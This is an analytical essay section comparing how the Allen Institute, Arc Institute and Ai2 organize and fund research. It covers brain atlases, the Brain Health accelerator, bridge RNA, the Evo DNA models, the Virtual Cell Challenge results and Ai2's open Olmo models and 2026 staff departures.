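In the Allen Institute's brain science division, a management team sets strategic goals and leads the development of new technology, according to the institute's *brain science management* page. Even a scientist with the title of investigator may lead one team within a larger program, as Anton Arkhipov will do for computer modeling in the newest program.

The institute's teams also share authorship. A January 2025 *Nature* paper on the institute's publication list has 39 authors. Kimberly Smith, whom the institute hired in 2003 as its first bench scientist, is listed third from last.

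Xconomy reported in 2012 that this way of working made recruitment harder, because academic scientists often like to explore their own ideas and win credit for them in publications. Jones needed talented people who were willing to work as a team, and the profile predicted that credit for any medical advance would probably go to somebody else. But he could offer a different kind of job. Smith, who had worked at universities and biotech startups, said she stayed because the data helped so many other laboratories. Amy Bernard, a neuroscientist who joined in 2005, had always wanted to work in a team with a common goal. The institute chose whom to interview for its own history, so it heard from people who had stayed.

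### From one institute to seven accelerators

About two years into the first project, Allen asked the team when they would map the human brain. Jones took this to mean that the institute had a future. It went on to map the developing mouse brain, the mouse spinal cord and the human brain, and in 2012 it began a ten-year program that led to the Brain Observatory.

Allen then applied the same method to other subjects. He founded an institute for cell science in 2014 and one for immunology in 2018. He also founded a group that recommends grants to scientists elsewhere. Cell Science worked much as Brain Science had. The Allen Institute (2016) reported that it had launched a "pipeline" to produce cell lines and images of living human cells. That year, the teams were all in one building, after being spread over three. By 2018 the whole organization had nearly 500 employees.

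The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics, which studies how activity across the whole brain produces behavior, followed in 2021, after Allen's death. It counts "the careers we nurture" among its measures of progress, along with discoveries, tools and collaborations. These measures are more academic than a factory's would be, which suggests that the organization has relaxed its factory model as it has grown.

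Under its current president, Rui Costa, the Allen Institute calls its main divisions "science accelerators". Its website lists seven: brain science, cell science, neural dynamics, immunology, synthetic biology, brain health and AI biodesign. Some are joint ventures. For example, Cosmic Log reported that the institute launched its synthetic biology hub with the University of Washington and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative.

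The institute also takes government money, which Janelia does not. The 2003 announcement mentioned seeking it. GeekWire later reported that the institute was leading a five-year effort to catalog the cell types of the human brain, with $173 million from the federal BRAIN Initiative. That is nearly $35 million a year, close to half of what Brain Science spent in 2016, though collaborators may share it. An institute that relies on grants of this size has to consider the government's priorities, but it can do far more with each dollar its donor provides.

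### How the Brain Health accelerator came together

On June 2, 2026, the institute announced its newest large program, the Brain Health accelerator, which aims to develop gene therapies for brain diseases. The institute lists Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, Huntington's and ALS as the first targets, and press reports also include Lewy body dementia.

The program has $400 million over 14 years. Half comes from the institute, whose main supporter is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation set up by Allen's estate. The family of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos gave $100 million. Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud computing business), the National Institutes of Health and the patient charity EverythingALS together provide the other $100 million.

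The institute formed the accelerator from staff in its Brain Science division, starting with nearly 60 people and planning to reach 200, according to GeekWire. Lein, who has been at the institute since 2004, runs the accelerator. About 30 outside organizations are taking part. Dirk Keene, a pathologist at the University of California San Diego, leads the center that collects donated human brain tissue.

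The $400 million comes to about $29 million a year over 14 years. At the 2016 cost of $240,000 per person, before inflation, that pays for about 120 people. Lein expects the total to grow as partners join, and it will have to if he wants 200 staff for most of that time. He said donors build the infrastructure and grants from the National Institutes of Health help to run it at scale. "I would say we can't do as much without them," he said.

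The scientific plan depends on the atlases. The teams will measure which genes are active in individual cells from healthy and diseased brains to find which cell types die first. Similar work has already shown that in Alzheimer's, a particular type of inhibitory neuron, a cell that quiets other neurons, dies first. The same measurements reveal enhancers, which are short stretches of DNA that switch a gene on only in certain cells. A virus can then carry a therapeutic gene and an enhancer into the brain, where the gene should work only in the cells that need it. In mice with a version of Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, such a therapy reduced seizures and early deaths.

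Lein hopes to start testing a treatment in people within five years, and ALS looks like a promising candidate because scientists know which cells it attacks. But the institute has never run a clinical trial, so it needs its collaborators to run one. The Transmitter's *Allen Institute sets sights on treatments for five brain diseases* also reported that the viruses can cause liver damage, immune reactions and death, and that it is hard to get them safely from the blood into the brain.

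The three outside scientists whom The Transmitter quoted were enthusiastic, but two of them either hoped to collaborate on the project or were already arranging to. The third, Walter Koroshetz, a former director of the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, expected it to be "really quite powerful".

### Data without explanations

"We've been descriptive in our nature for our whole existence," Lein told GeekWire. Critics of large-scale neuroscience would call that a weakness. They complain that a large project can collect an enormous amount of data about the brain without explaining how any of it works.

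*"Big Data" and Industrialisation of Neurosciences* (Frégnac, 2018) counted the institute's MindScope program, which built the Brain Observatory, among the ventures of unprecedented scale that were changing the field, and asked whether these ventures offered a "safe roadmap" to understanding the brain. An article in Nautilus argued that scientists need a theory first to know which details matter. Weather forecasters, for example, know from theories of fluids and heat to measure pressure and temperature rather than start from every atom in the atmosphere. Neuroscience has no comparable theories.

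An essay in Inference, which uses the Allen Institute as its example of a "brain observatory", compares explanation to the concept of specific gravity. Physicists need it to explain why a waterlogged coffin sinks and a hollow metal sphere floats, but nobody can observe it directly. On this view, even with a complete catalog of things that sink and things that float, someone would still have to come up with the concept.

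*Progress and ongoing conceptual challenges "on the way to integrative human neuroscience"* (2026) warns that when research depends on large sums from a few sources, non-scientific arguments have more influence on what gets studied. The atlas is a fair example because one rich man chose it, although he first spent two years talking to scientists.

The institute replies that it deliberately collects data without a hypothesis. De Vries and colleagues argue that earlier vision research mostly studied one brain area at a time, using images tuned to individual neurons, and that theorists lacked the broad, unbiased surveys they needed to test their models. Because such a survey isn't designed around one question, researchers can also use it to answer questions its designers never thought of.

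Fritsche and colleagues, who worked outside the institute, found an effect in the Observatory's recordings that the survey was not designed to look for. Seeing a striped pattern once weakened a neuron's response to the same pattern up to 22 seconds later, even with other images in between. Nitzan and colleagues noticed that the electrical probes aimed at the visual areas also passed through the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and used the data to study how these regions communicate. Schneider and colleagues used the recordings to support a hypothesis about synchronized brain rhythms, then tested it further with their own experiments, in which they silenced part of the brain.

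By 2022, the Observatory's first two datasets had been reused in 104 papers or preprints, whose first authors came from 50 institutions. More than 2,100 articles had cited the original mouse atlas by 2018, though citation is a looser measure than reuse. *The Allen Mouse Brain Common Coordinate Framework* (Wang, Ding and colleagues), which describes a later three-dimensional reference map, has 836 citations.

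These numbers show that other scientists want the data, but they are weaker evidence that the critics are wrong. Many of the 104 papers used the recordings to check software or to compare with the researchers' own results, which is useful but explains nothing about the brain. The three authors, all from the institute, think it is too early to judge the datasets' long-term relevance. The counts also don't show what else the money could have bought. The brain science institute's 2016 budget would have paid for about 50 HHMI investigators, who would also have produced many papers.

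Citation counts can also understate how much a dataset is used. Google Scholar had tracked only five citations for a small dataset from Janelia's GCaMP team, but De Vries and colleagues estimated that more than 100 papers had used it. Many had cited a different paper or nothing. The people who collect shared data therefore often get no credit for it, which is a problem for an institute whose staff do little else.

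The critics have a stronger case for some kinds of data than for others. A gene's activity in an adult brain changes fairly slowly, so a single standard procedure gives results most scientists will accept. Neurons in an awake animal respond differently from moment to moment, as de Vries and colleagues point out, and somebody has to choose what the animal sees and how to record the neurons. The Observatory recorded more than 63,000 neurons with a version of GCaMP, and more than 40,000 with electrical probes. When the institute's scientists compared the same brain areas in the two sets, the results differed substantially until the scientists corrected for each method's biases. An outsider who downloaded only one set could easily mistake a bias of the recording method for a property of the brain.

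A therapy that targets cells identified in the atlases and works in patients would be better evidence of the institute's value than citations are. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the fault could lie with the atlas or with the virus that delivers the therapy.

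## Arc Institute: funded investigators beside engineering centers

The founders of the Arc Institute planned from the start to have both small labs and project teams. Janelia started with small labs and added teams two years after it opened, while the Allen Institute gives priority to teams and individual investigators have a modest place inside them. Donors such as Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, have backed Arc with more than $650 million, according to Big Think's *How Arc Institute is bringing science into the century of biology*. Arc's Core Investigators lead their own labs, choose their own questions and don't have to apply for grants. Arc also has five Technology Centers, where professional scientists and engineers build and improve tools.

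### Fast Grants

Arc's three founders are Collison, the biochemist Silvana Konermann, who runs the institute, and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu. They had worked together on Fast Grants, a program that Hsu, Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen set up early in the pandemic to fund research on Covid-19. Applications took 30 minutes, and successful applicants got between $10,000 and $500,000 within two weeks and sometimes within 48 hours. Hsu told Big Think that a standard National Institutes of Health grant, worth $250,000 a year, takes about a year to arrive, and that the agency rejects 90% of applications.

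By the end of 2020 the program had made 260 grants, according to a news article that the blogger plawiuk (2021) reposted. One went to SalivaDirect, a Yale project that showed saliva worked as well as a deep nasal swab for Covid tests. The project couldn't get money quickly enough from Yale's School of Public Health, although Yale has an endowment of over $30 billion.

The organizers then surveyed 80 of the recipients, and Cowen posted some of the answers in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). Of those surveyed, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. The most important answer for Arc was that 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend all their existing funding however they liked.

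Fast Grants was only a loose rehearsal for Arc, though Konermann calls it a "dry run." Fast Grants paid modest sums for specific projects in an emergency, while Arc pays large sums for eight years to people who need not name a project. Only the 78% figure connects the two. It came from people who had just received money from the organizers, and it shows that scientists want to do different work, not that the work would be better. Still, these were established scientists who had already won grants, and most of them were telling a funder that those grants had paid for research they would not have chosen.

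Hsu and Konermann also had in mind the working example of the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, which relied heavily on private donors. They met there in the 2010s, in Feng Zhang's lab.

### Eight years for investigators, permanent posts for engineers

A Core Investigator gets a renewable eight-year appointment and a guaranteed annual budget that covers a lab of up to 18 people, according to *Arc's Scientific Community*. A new group leader at Janelia starts with two people, so Arc commits much more to each investigator and has to choose fewer of them. Konermann defends this arrangement by arguing that an investigator whose project is failing after a month can stop and work on a better one, whereas a grant would tie the money to the failing project.

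Arc's investigators may also hold faculty posts at its partner universities, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of California San Francisco. Those who do can fall back on that post if Arc does not renew them, an option Janelia's group leaders lack. Outsiders cannot yet tell how strict Arc will be about renewal, because the earliest eight-year terms cannot end before 2029.

Arc Institute has 14 investigator labs and more than 400 staff. It lists nine Core Investigators, including Hsu and Konermann. The other labs presumably belong to its Science Fellows, who start running a lab straight after their doctorates. Arc also gives five years of unrestricted funding to Innovation Investigators, professors who stay at the partner universities. Even with 18 people each, the 14 labs would employ only about 250, so at least 150 of Arc's staff must work in the Technology Centers or in administration.

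One of the five centers measures DNA, RNA and proteins on a large scale (multi-omics). Another edits genomes, two build models of disease (one in human cells and tissues, the other in animals), and the last writes software and trains AI models. Arc Institute's *Technologies drive scientific progress* set out the original staffing plan, which gave each center a senior director, a research budget and 10 to 20 scientists.

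These scientists have permanent posts, which Arc does not offer its investigators, and salaries competitive with industry's. Universities do roughly the opposite. Arc reasons that know-how leaves with the person who has it, so the institute loses more when a good sequencing engineer goes than when an investigator moves on after eight or sixteen years.

Arc expected many of the recruits to come from biotechnology companies, and many did. Nine of the eleven center leaders profiled in Arc Institute's *Arc Technology Centers* had worked in industry. One exception, Alexander Dobin, is a rare example of someone who made an academic career out of tools. He wrote a widely used program for analyzing RNA data while at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

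Part of a center's job is to test and improve technologies invented elsewhere, which academic labs often cannot get money to do. Rubin made a similar complaint about universities when he planned Janelia. Some centers also run a shared facility. Arc's planners made the sequencing service a separate unit within the multi-omics center so that routine requests from labs would not take over the center's own research.

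### How work passes between labs and centers

Arc Institute's launch announcement described a "positive feedback loop". Investigators would run into biological questions they lacked the tools to answer, the centers would build the tools, and the labs would use them and come back with new questions. The announcement did not specify who would have priority when a center could not serve every lab.

The centers have since taken on a second role as what Arc calls the "driving force" behind two institute-wide projects, neither of which appeared in the launch announcement. The Virtual Cell Initiative aims to build an AI model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a change in its genes. The Alzheimer's Disease Initiative grows three-dimensional models of human brain tissue from several types of cell, alters genes in them to see the effects, and looks for causes that different risk factors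 share, with the goal of developing new drugs. Arc's list of early achievements does not yet include anything from the Alzheimer's initiative.

Both projects look more like the Allen Institute's managed teams than like the loop in the announcement. Dara Leto's group turns down genes in one cell type after another and records the effects, to supply training data for the virtual cell. Other groups, including the sequencing platform under Miles Duncan, still serve both the initiatives and investigators' own research.

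Investigators can join the initiatives, and several have. *Virtual Cell Challenge* (Roohani, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Arc's virtual cell competition, has 21 authors, including four center leaders and four Core Investigators. But Arc has promised its investigators complete freedom, so it can't order them to take part. It therefore needed permanent staff before it could commit to any project that would take years.

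### Bridge RNA

Arc's best-known laboratory discovery came from Hsu's lab and concerns jumping genes, pieces of DNA that can cut themselves out of a genome and insert themselves elsewhere. Rubin and Spradling's fruit fly method relied on one, but they could not choose where it landed. In June 2024, Hsu, Konermann and nine colleagues explained in *Nature* how jumping genes in the bacterial IS110 family find their landing places.

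When one of these elements cuts itself out, its two ends join to make a circle. This completes a genetic switch, and the cell starts copying part of the element into RNA. The RNA folds into two loops, one matching a stretch of the bacterium's genome and the other matching the element. An enzyme made by the element holds the RNA and both pieces of DNA together and splices one piece of DNA into the other. The researchers called this RNA a bridge RNA.

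Each loop recognizes DNA by pairing with its genetic letters, so a scientist can rewrite one loop to choose what to insert and the other to choose where. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the team inserted a gene at the chosen site with more than 60% efficiency, and about 94% of the insertions were in the right place. The same system can cut out or flip the DNA between two chosen sites. CRISPR, the standard gene-editing tool, normally cuts the DNA and leaves the cell to repair the break, often imprecisely. Human cells proved harder to edit than bacteria, but in 2025 Hsu's lab reported a related system that inserted DNA into the human genome with up to 20% efficiency.

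The work depended on the funded-investigator side of Arc. Nobody had set out to deliver a product. In Hsu's lab, staff scientist Matthew Durrant and Berkeley graduate student Nicholas Perry led the experiments. A group at the University of Tokyo determined the structure of the molecules.

It is less clear that the discovery needed Arc. In the same month, a small group at the University of Sydney reported in *Nature Communications* that IS110 elements and their relatives use a programmable RNA to find their targets. By Janelia's deletion test, the basic discovery would have happened anyway, although Hsu's team developed the technology further.

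### The Evo models

Evo is a language model for DNA. It learns to predict the next genetic letter, much as a chatbot's underlying model learns to predict the next piece of text. Researchers at Arc and Stanford trained the first version, published in 2024, on the genomes of microbes and the viruses that infect them. They trained Evo 2, released in February 2025 and later published in *Nature*, on 9.3 trillion letters from every branch of life, but left out some viruses for safety reasons.

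Researchers used Evo 2 to predict which mutations cause disease without training it on examples labeled harmful or harmless. They used the model to calculate the probability of a gene's normal sequence and of the same sequence with one change. If the change made the sequence much less probable, they took that as a sign that such changes rarely survive evolution. This method separated harmful from harmless changes with more than 90% accuracy in BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. BRCA1 is one of the most heavily studied human genes, so the figure may not hold for little-studied genes. In 2025 a team led by Brian Hie of Stanford used Evo models to design whole genomes for a virus that attacks bacteria. The team tested about 300 designs in the lab, and 16 produced working viruses.

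Training Evo 2 took several months on more than 2,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, three months of that costs about $8.6 million, or 34 years of the standard grant that Hsu described. The preprint had about 50 authors, including engineers from Arc and NVIDIA and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who worked on the model during a sabbatical. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, analyzed the model's internals using the method that had revealed the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude. It found patterns that appeared at the boundaries between the parts of a gene that code for protein and the parts that do not.

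An ordinary investigator's lab could not have done this alone, even with a leader free to try. But the idea did not come from a manager. Hsu's and Hie's groups led the project, and Durrant, the staff scientist behind the bridge RNA work, helped lead both versions of Evo. His long-term post, with few teaching or management duties, let him move from jumping genes to genome models as the work required. On an ordinary career path he would probably have spent those years looking for a professorship.

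### State and the simple baselines

Of Arc's projects, the virtual cell depends most on the centers. Its data come from Perturb-seq experiments, in which scientists turn down one gene in each of many thousands of cells, then measure each cell's RNA to see which other genes became more or less active. Humans have about 20,000 genes and hundreds of cell types, some of which barely survive in a dish, so no institute can run every experiment. Arc wants a model that predicts the results of the experiments it can't run. The Audacious Project, a funding program run by TED, chose the initiative for a grant in 2025.

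Arc released its first such model, State, in June 2025. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026), it has two parts. One was trained on data from 167 million undisturbed cells to turn a single cell's measurements into a compact description. The other was trained on data from more than 100 million disturbed cells, in 70 cell lines, to predict how that description changes when a drug is added or a gene is turned down. Arc reported that State outperformed every published method, and Nexithon called the matter "settled".

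The question in this field is whether large models do better than very simple rules, called baselines. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders published a comparison in *Nature Methods* that used cells in which scientists had turned up two genes at once. Their main baseline added the effects of each gene alone. As Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) recounts, they tested five large models trained on single-cell data and two other deep-learning models, and all seven made larger errors than this baseline. The models should have been especially good at finding pairs of genes whose joint effect differs from the sum, but none did better at this than a rule that always predicts no difference.

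State was not among the seven. Defenders of the models also argue that the usual error measures are badly calibrated, and they have a point. Turning one gene up or down leaves most others nearly unchanged, so a rule that predicts very little change will score well on average while giving a biologist no useful information. But a model that is supposed to replace experiments should be able to beat addition on some measure agreed on beforehand.

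### Two years of the Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc tried to settle such arguments with a public competition. It measured the effects of turning down 300 genes in one line of human embryonic stem cells, about 300,000 cells in all, gave competitors part of the data and asked them to predict the rest. Arc was following the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which had performed strongly in a similar contest. According to the trade publication GEN, State was the initial baseline for competitors to beat. More than 1,200 teams submitted results in 2025.

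Arc scored entries on how well a model told the effects of different genes apart, how well it identified which genes had changed, and how large its average error was across all genes. Almost every model had a larger average error than the baseline. The scoring did not penalize entries for doing worse than the baseline, so the leading teams ignored average error and worked on the other two scores.

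Competitors then found that they could raise the first score just by exaggerating their predictions. Towards the end of the contest, *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that some people had outscored the top models by applying simple transformations to random data. Arc thought it unfair to change the rules halfway through, so it added another $100,000 prize for the best average rank across seven measures. A team from the company Altos Labs won it.

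Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025) acknowledged that the models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics". The winning team, from the Chinese company BioMap, had made a similar observation and therefore added simple statistics to its neural network. The third-place team used a statistical method throughout. The company Turbine placed a regression model near the top. Its *How did we get a regression model to the top of the Virtual Cell Challenge* argued that, with relevant data, a model can approach the reproducibility of a real experiment for some effects, but that the contest had been too easy to prove much more.

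Arc had built a model, designed the benchmark and chosen the scoring method, which is an awkward combination of roles. In its favor, the benchmark was public enough for outsiders to find the flaw, and Arc published results that reflected poorly on its own field.

The 2026 contest was harder. Arc ran new experiments in six cell lines and gave competitors no training data from them, only measurements of the undisturbed cells and a list of genes to turn down. Competitors could tune their models against three of the lines, and Arc held back the other three for the final test. It also replaced the three scores with an average of six because, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), a narrow set of measures had encouraged people to optimize for the measures instead of the biology.

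The results came out in November 2026. Illumina, which makes most of the world's DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348. Xaira Therapeutics, an AI drug company, came third with 0.3263. The fullest account is DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), whose title says that the top seven all used real experiments to find their answers.

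That was possible because researchers had already done most of the experiments in other cells. Of the 300 genes in the test, 277 appeared in public data from a leukemia cell line and 298 in data from two other lines. The leading teams started with the measured effect of turning down a gene in other cells and adjusted it for the new cell. Even Xaira, which had a model trained on more than 37 million cells, used such experiments to correct that model's output. FlowState, a team of two, had no laboratory and no large pretrained model. It made 222 public datasets from 128 studies comparable, even though the labs had used different methods and sometimes different names for the same gene.

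Arc's analysis of the ten best models on the tuning data found two weaknesses. First, the models underestimated how much the effects of turning down the same gene differ between two kinds of cell. The measured similarity was 0.55, but the models predicted 0.77 to 0.89. They had learned what cell types have in common but little of what distinguishes them. Second, they predicted far too many changes. In the real cells, a typical experiment significantly altered between 22 and 44 genes, while Illumina's winning model predicted about 500, so roughly nine in ten of its predictions were false.

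At the prize ceremony, David Burke, one of Arc's AI advisers, said that current models add little to what a scientist can learn from real measurements in another cell line. This is a more precise version of the 2025 criticism, and harder to dismiss as a dispute about scoring. Google's *CellGemma* makes a stronger claim for a newer model, reporting that it captures nearly 50% more biological signal than a simple statistical average. That result comes from the developer's own test, so it is weaker evidence than a result from a contest in which someone else holds the answers.

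### More data, or better data

Illumina credited its win to data. Its Billion Cell Atlas records the effects of altering genes in more than 200 cell lines, and Illumina (2026) said the result showed what could be done "when the right biological data is coupled with the right models". The company has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells the machines that produce such data. But its lead over FlowState was five times the gap between second and seventh place, which suggests that a large private dataset helped.

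Arc had already decided to buy more data. In January 2026 it announced a partnership with Tahoe Therapeutics, a company that builds AI models of cells to design drugs, and Biohub, a large nonprofit institute that combines AI with biology. Tahoe would measure more than 120 million cells across 225,000 combinations of a drug and a patient's cells, and each partner would contribute several million dollars or more. An earlier Tahoe dataset of 100 million cells, which Arc distributes, had been downloaded more than 250,000 times. The new dataset would cover over four times as many combinations as the earlier one, but with only about 530 cells for each, roughly half the number that Arc measured per gene in its 2025 contest.

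The partners chose variety over depth, which could turn out to be a mistake. In November 2026 Cellular Intelligence, which has its own cell model, announced a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which researchers compared more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels. They found that many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, and that better measurements may help more than additional cells when a model has to represent individual cells accurately. Many noisy cells may be good enough for predicting average effects, which accounted for most of the leading teams' progress in 2026.

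The deal also departs from the Allen Institute's rule of immediate release. Tahoe, Arc and Biohub will share the new data among themselves first and release them to everyone "ultimately", but they did not give a date.

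## Ai2: a founder-funded institute in artificial intelligence

Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, in Seattle in 2014, eleven years after he founded his brain institute. The two are separate, but both organize their researchers into managed teams and give most of their results away. Ai2 is the closest thing in AI to a test of the campus model. One important difference from the biology institutes is that Ai2 competes for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

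### Early projects and staff

Allen picked Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, to run Ai2. Etzioni led it for nine years, according to the encyclopedia article *Allen Institute for AI*. One early project, Aristo, aimed to build a program that could answer school science questions. In 2019 the program correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade exam. Another team built Semantic Scholar, a free search engine that indexes hundreds of millions of papers, according to NeuronFeed's *Truly open AI research*.

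Ai2's most influential early result was ELMo, released in 2018. Programs at the time usually gave a word such as "bank" the same numerical description wherever it appeared. ELMo's description depended on the rest of the sentence, so a program could tell a river bank from a savings bank. Peter Clark, who led Aristo, said on Ai2's blog in 2026 that ELMo helped set the stage for large language models. That is fair, though Google's BERT overtook it within the year.

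Research managers, later called senior directors, ran the main teams. Several of Ai2's leading researchers were also professors at the University of Washington, in the same city. Ai2 also hires postdocs, called Young Investigators. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* advertises one of these posts at $159,650, on a joint project with the Allen Institute to test whether a model trained on biology texts interprets brain-cell data better than one trained only on cell data.

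Ai2 had roughly 200 staff in March 2026. For 2023, the nonprofit data compilers Cause IQ and Intellispect list 245 and 301 staff respectively. Ai2 spent $110.9 million in 2023, or roughly $370,000 to $450,000 per person. That is well above the $240,000 per person at the brain science institute in 2016, without adjusting for inflation.

### A year's money at a time

ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, which collects the institute's tax filings, shows that Ai2 received $203.7 million in contributions in 2024, 99% of its income, and spent $145.4 million. Interest brought in less than $700,000. Ai2's net assets would have covered about two months of spending at the end of 2023 and not quite seven months a year later, after an unusually good year for donations.

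Ai2 therefore has little or no endowment. The summaries do not name the donors, but GeekWire reports that the money came first from Allen's company, Vulcan, then from his estate, and now comes mainly from the Fund for Science and Technology, which also supports the Allen Institute. If the fund stopped its support, Ai2 would have very little time to find another donor. Jody Allen, Paul Allen's sister, sits on Ai2's board and, according to Ai2, chairs the fund.

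### What "fully open" includes

Since 2024 Ai2's best-known work has been Olmo, a family of language models. A model's weights are the billions of numbers inside it. Some companies keep the weights of their best models secret and let outsiders only send in text and read the reply. Others publish the weights, so anyone can run and modify the model, but not the training data. Ai2 publishes Olmo's weights, training data, code, training logs and the tools it used to test the model, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

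Olmo's code, data and checkpoints let outsiders do things that the weights alone do not. With the code and data, a laboratory with enough computers can repeat the training with one change. Checkpoints show when during training an ability appeared. The data also let a researcher look up the text the model was trained on. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) quotes Yuan He, formerly of the University of Oxford, who used Olmo to study why models treat two equivalent statements of a fact differently. He and his colleagues traced the difference to how often the names involved appeared in the training text. Outsiders could not do that study on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because they cannot count the names in the training text.

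After the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model only continues whatever text it receives. A second stage, post-training, teaches it to follow instructions. Tülu is Ai2's recipe for post-training, published with its data and code. In broad terms, the developers show the model examples of good answers, then pairs of answers in which one is better, and finally reward it for succeeding at tasks. *Olmo 3*, released in late 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, covers both stages, and Ai2 published the intermediate models from each step along with the finished ones.

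Ai2 estimates that "in some cases" exploratory work, as opposed to the final training run, takes up 82% of the computing for a model. It argues that when a company keeps the results secret, other laboratories pay to repeat the work. The argument is sound as long as other laboratories can afford to train models.

EleutherAI, a much smaller nonprofit, released Pythia, a set of models with public data and checkpoints, in 2023, the year before the first Olmo. So the idea was not unique to Ai2 by Janelia's deletion test, which is whether somebody else would have done the work. But EleutherAI's models were mostly small and did not get post-training like Tülu's, and few other organizations had both the money to keep going and no product to protect.

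### The $152 million award

In August 2025 the U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chip maker Nvidia announced five years of support for Ai2 to build open models for scientists. The project is called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). ("Multimodal" models handle images and other data as well as text.) NSF says it is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million.

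These two sums are different kinds of funding. NSF's share is a cash award under a program for research infrastructure that is too expensive for an ordinary grant. A third-party copy of NSF's award record, *Research Infrastructure*, lists an estimated total of $75 million through July 2030, of which NSF had formally committed $18.1 million. HigherGov gives the same figure for August 2025, when the award began. The rest presumably depends on NSF's budgets in later years.

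Much of Nvidia's share is equipment. GeekWire reported that the company would supply its HGX B300 systems and the software to run them, and CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes the $77 million as "technology, resources, and expertise". Neither Nvidia nor Ai2 has published a split between cash and equipment, or said how they priced the machines. Donating chips valued at list price costs the manufacturer much less than giving the same sum in cash, so $152 million probably overstates the cost to the two sponsors, though it may be a fair measure of what Ai2 would have paid.

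The award is worth about $30 million a year over five years, or a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024. Ai2 said it would spend the money mainly on computing, and the award also supports research teams at four universities. It therefore provides what was hardest for Ai2 to buy, but does little to cover the salaries of people working on other projects. It also gives Ai2 a second set of sponsors, who specifically want open models. Because Ai2 has an obligation to NSF until 2030, it can't easily drop language models, even if its main donor would prefer it to work on something else.

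For now, both sponsors have their own reasons to favor openness. NSF announced the award as part of the White House's plan for American leadership in AI, and Nvidia sells the chips that users of open models need.

### March 2026

On March 12, 2026, Ai2 told its staff that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, would leave the next day. Farhadi, a computer vision specialist, joined Ai2 in 2015 and helped found its spinout Xnor.ai, which Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. He came back from Apple to run the institute in July 2023. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, left as well. Clark became interim chief executive, as he had in 2022 when Etzioni stepped down.

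Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, Lebrecht and two research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi co-led Olmo and was a lead scientist on the NSF project. Krishna led Molmo, Ai2's models for images and text. They joined the Superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI.

By May the number was at least ten. GeekWire named six more researchers (Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski) and described the group as including the core of the Olmo effort. Microsoft confirmed the hires and Ai2 confirmed the departures. An Ai2 spokesperson referred to "a small number of departures", which is accurate, since ten people are about 5% of the staff. But a team can lose its ability to train a good model even when only a small share of the institute's staff leaves.

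### The reasons given

Bill Hilf, Ai2's board chair, gave the only detailed explanation on the record. He told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with those companies was the best use of charitable money. Hilf also said he and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months, and that Ai2 had full funding for every program planned for 2026.

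Farhadi's statements fit this account but do not confirm it. When he left, he thanked his colleagues and listed their achievements. When he joined Microsoft, he wrote about a chance to do something "beyond what a frontier lab can do alone".

The other explanation comes from people whom GeekWire did not name. They said that the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing its general annual support for Ai2 with a process in which Ai2 would submit proposals, and that the fund was likely to favor practical uses of AI over building models. GeekWire concluded that the change helped explain why the model builders left. In the reply GeekWire quoted, a spokesperson for the fund neither confirmed nor denied the new process, but said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its program strategies.

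The departures, Hilf's view of the costs, and the money for 2026 are all well documented. The change in the fund's process rests on anonymous sources, though they seem well informed. It is reasonable to infer that this change led some researchers to leave, because anyone planning to train models over several years has good reason to care about funding for the year after next. But GeekWire quoted none of the other researchers on their reasons.

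### Costs or competition?

Hilf's argument about costs is correct but incomplete. The Fund for Science and Technology has $3.1 billion. If it paid out 5% a year, roughly the legal minimum for most American private foundations, that would be $155 million. This is only slightly more than Ai2 spent in 2024, and the fund also supports bioscience and environmental work. No plausible increase would bring Ai2's budget near the billions that the companies spend.

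But Ai2 had never worked at that scale. Olmo 3 was a modest model by the standards of the companies, and its value to researchers came from its openness. The cost of the very largest models explains why Farhadi could not do what he wanted at Ai2, but not why people who had chosen to build smaller open models all left within a few months, just after Ai2 had secured the largest supply of computing in its history.

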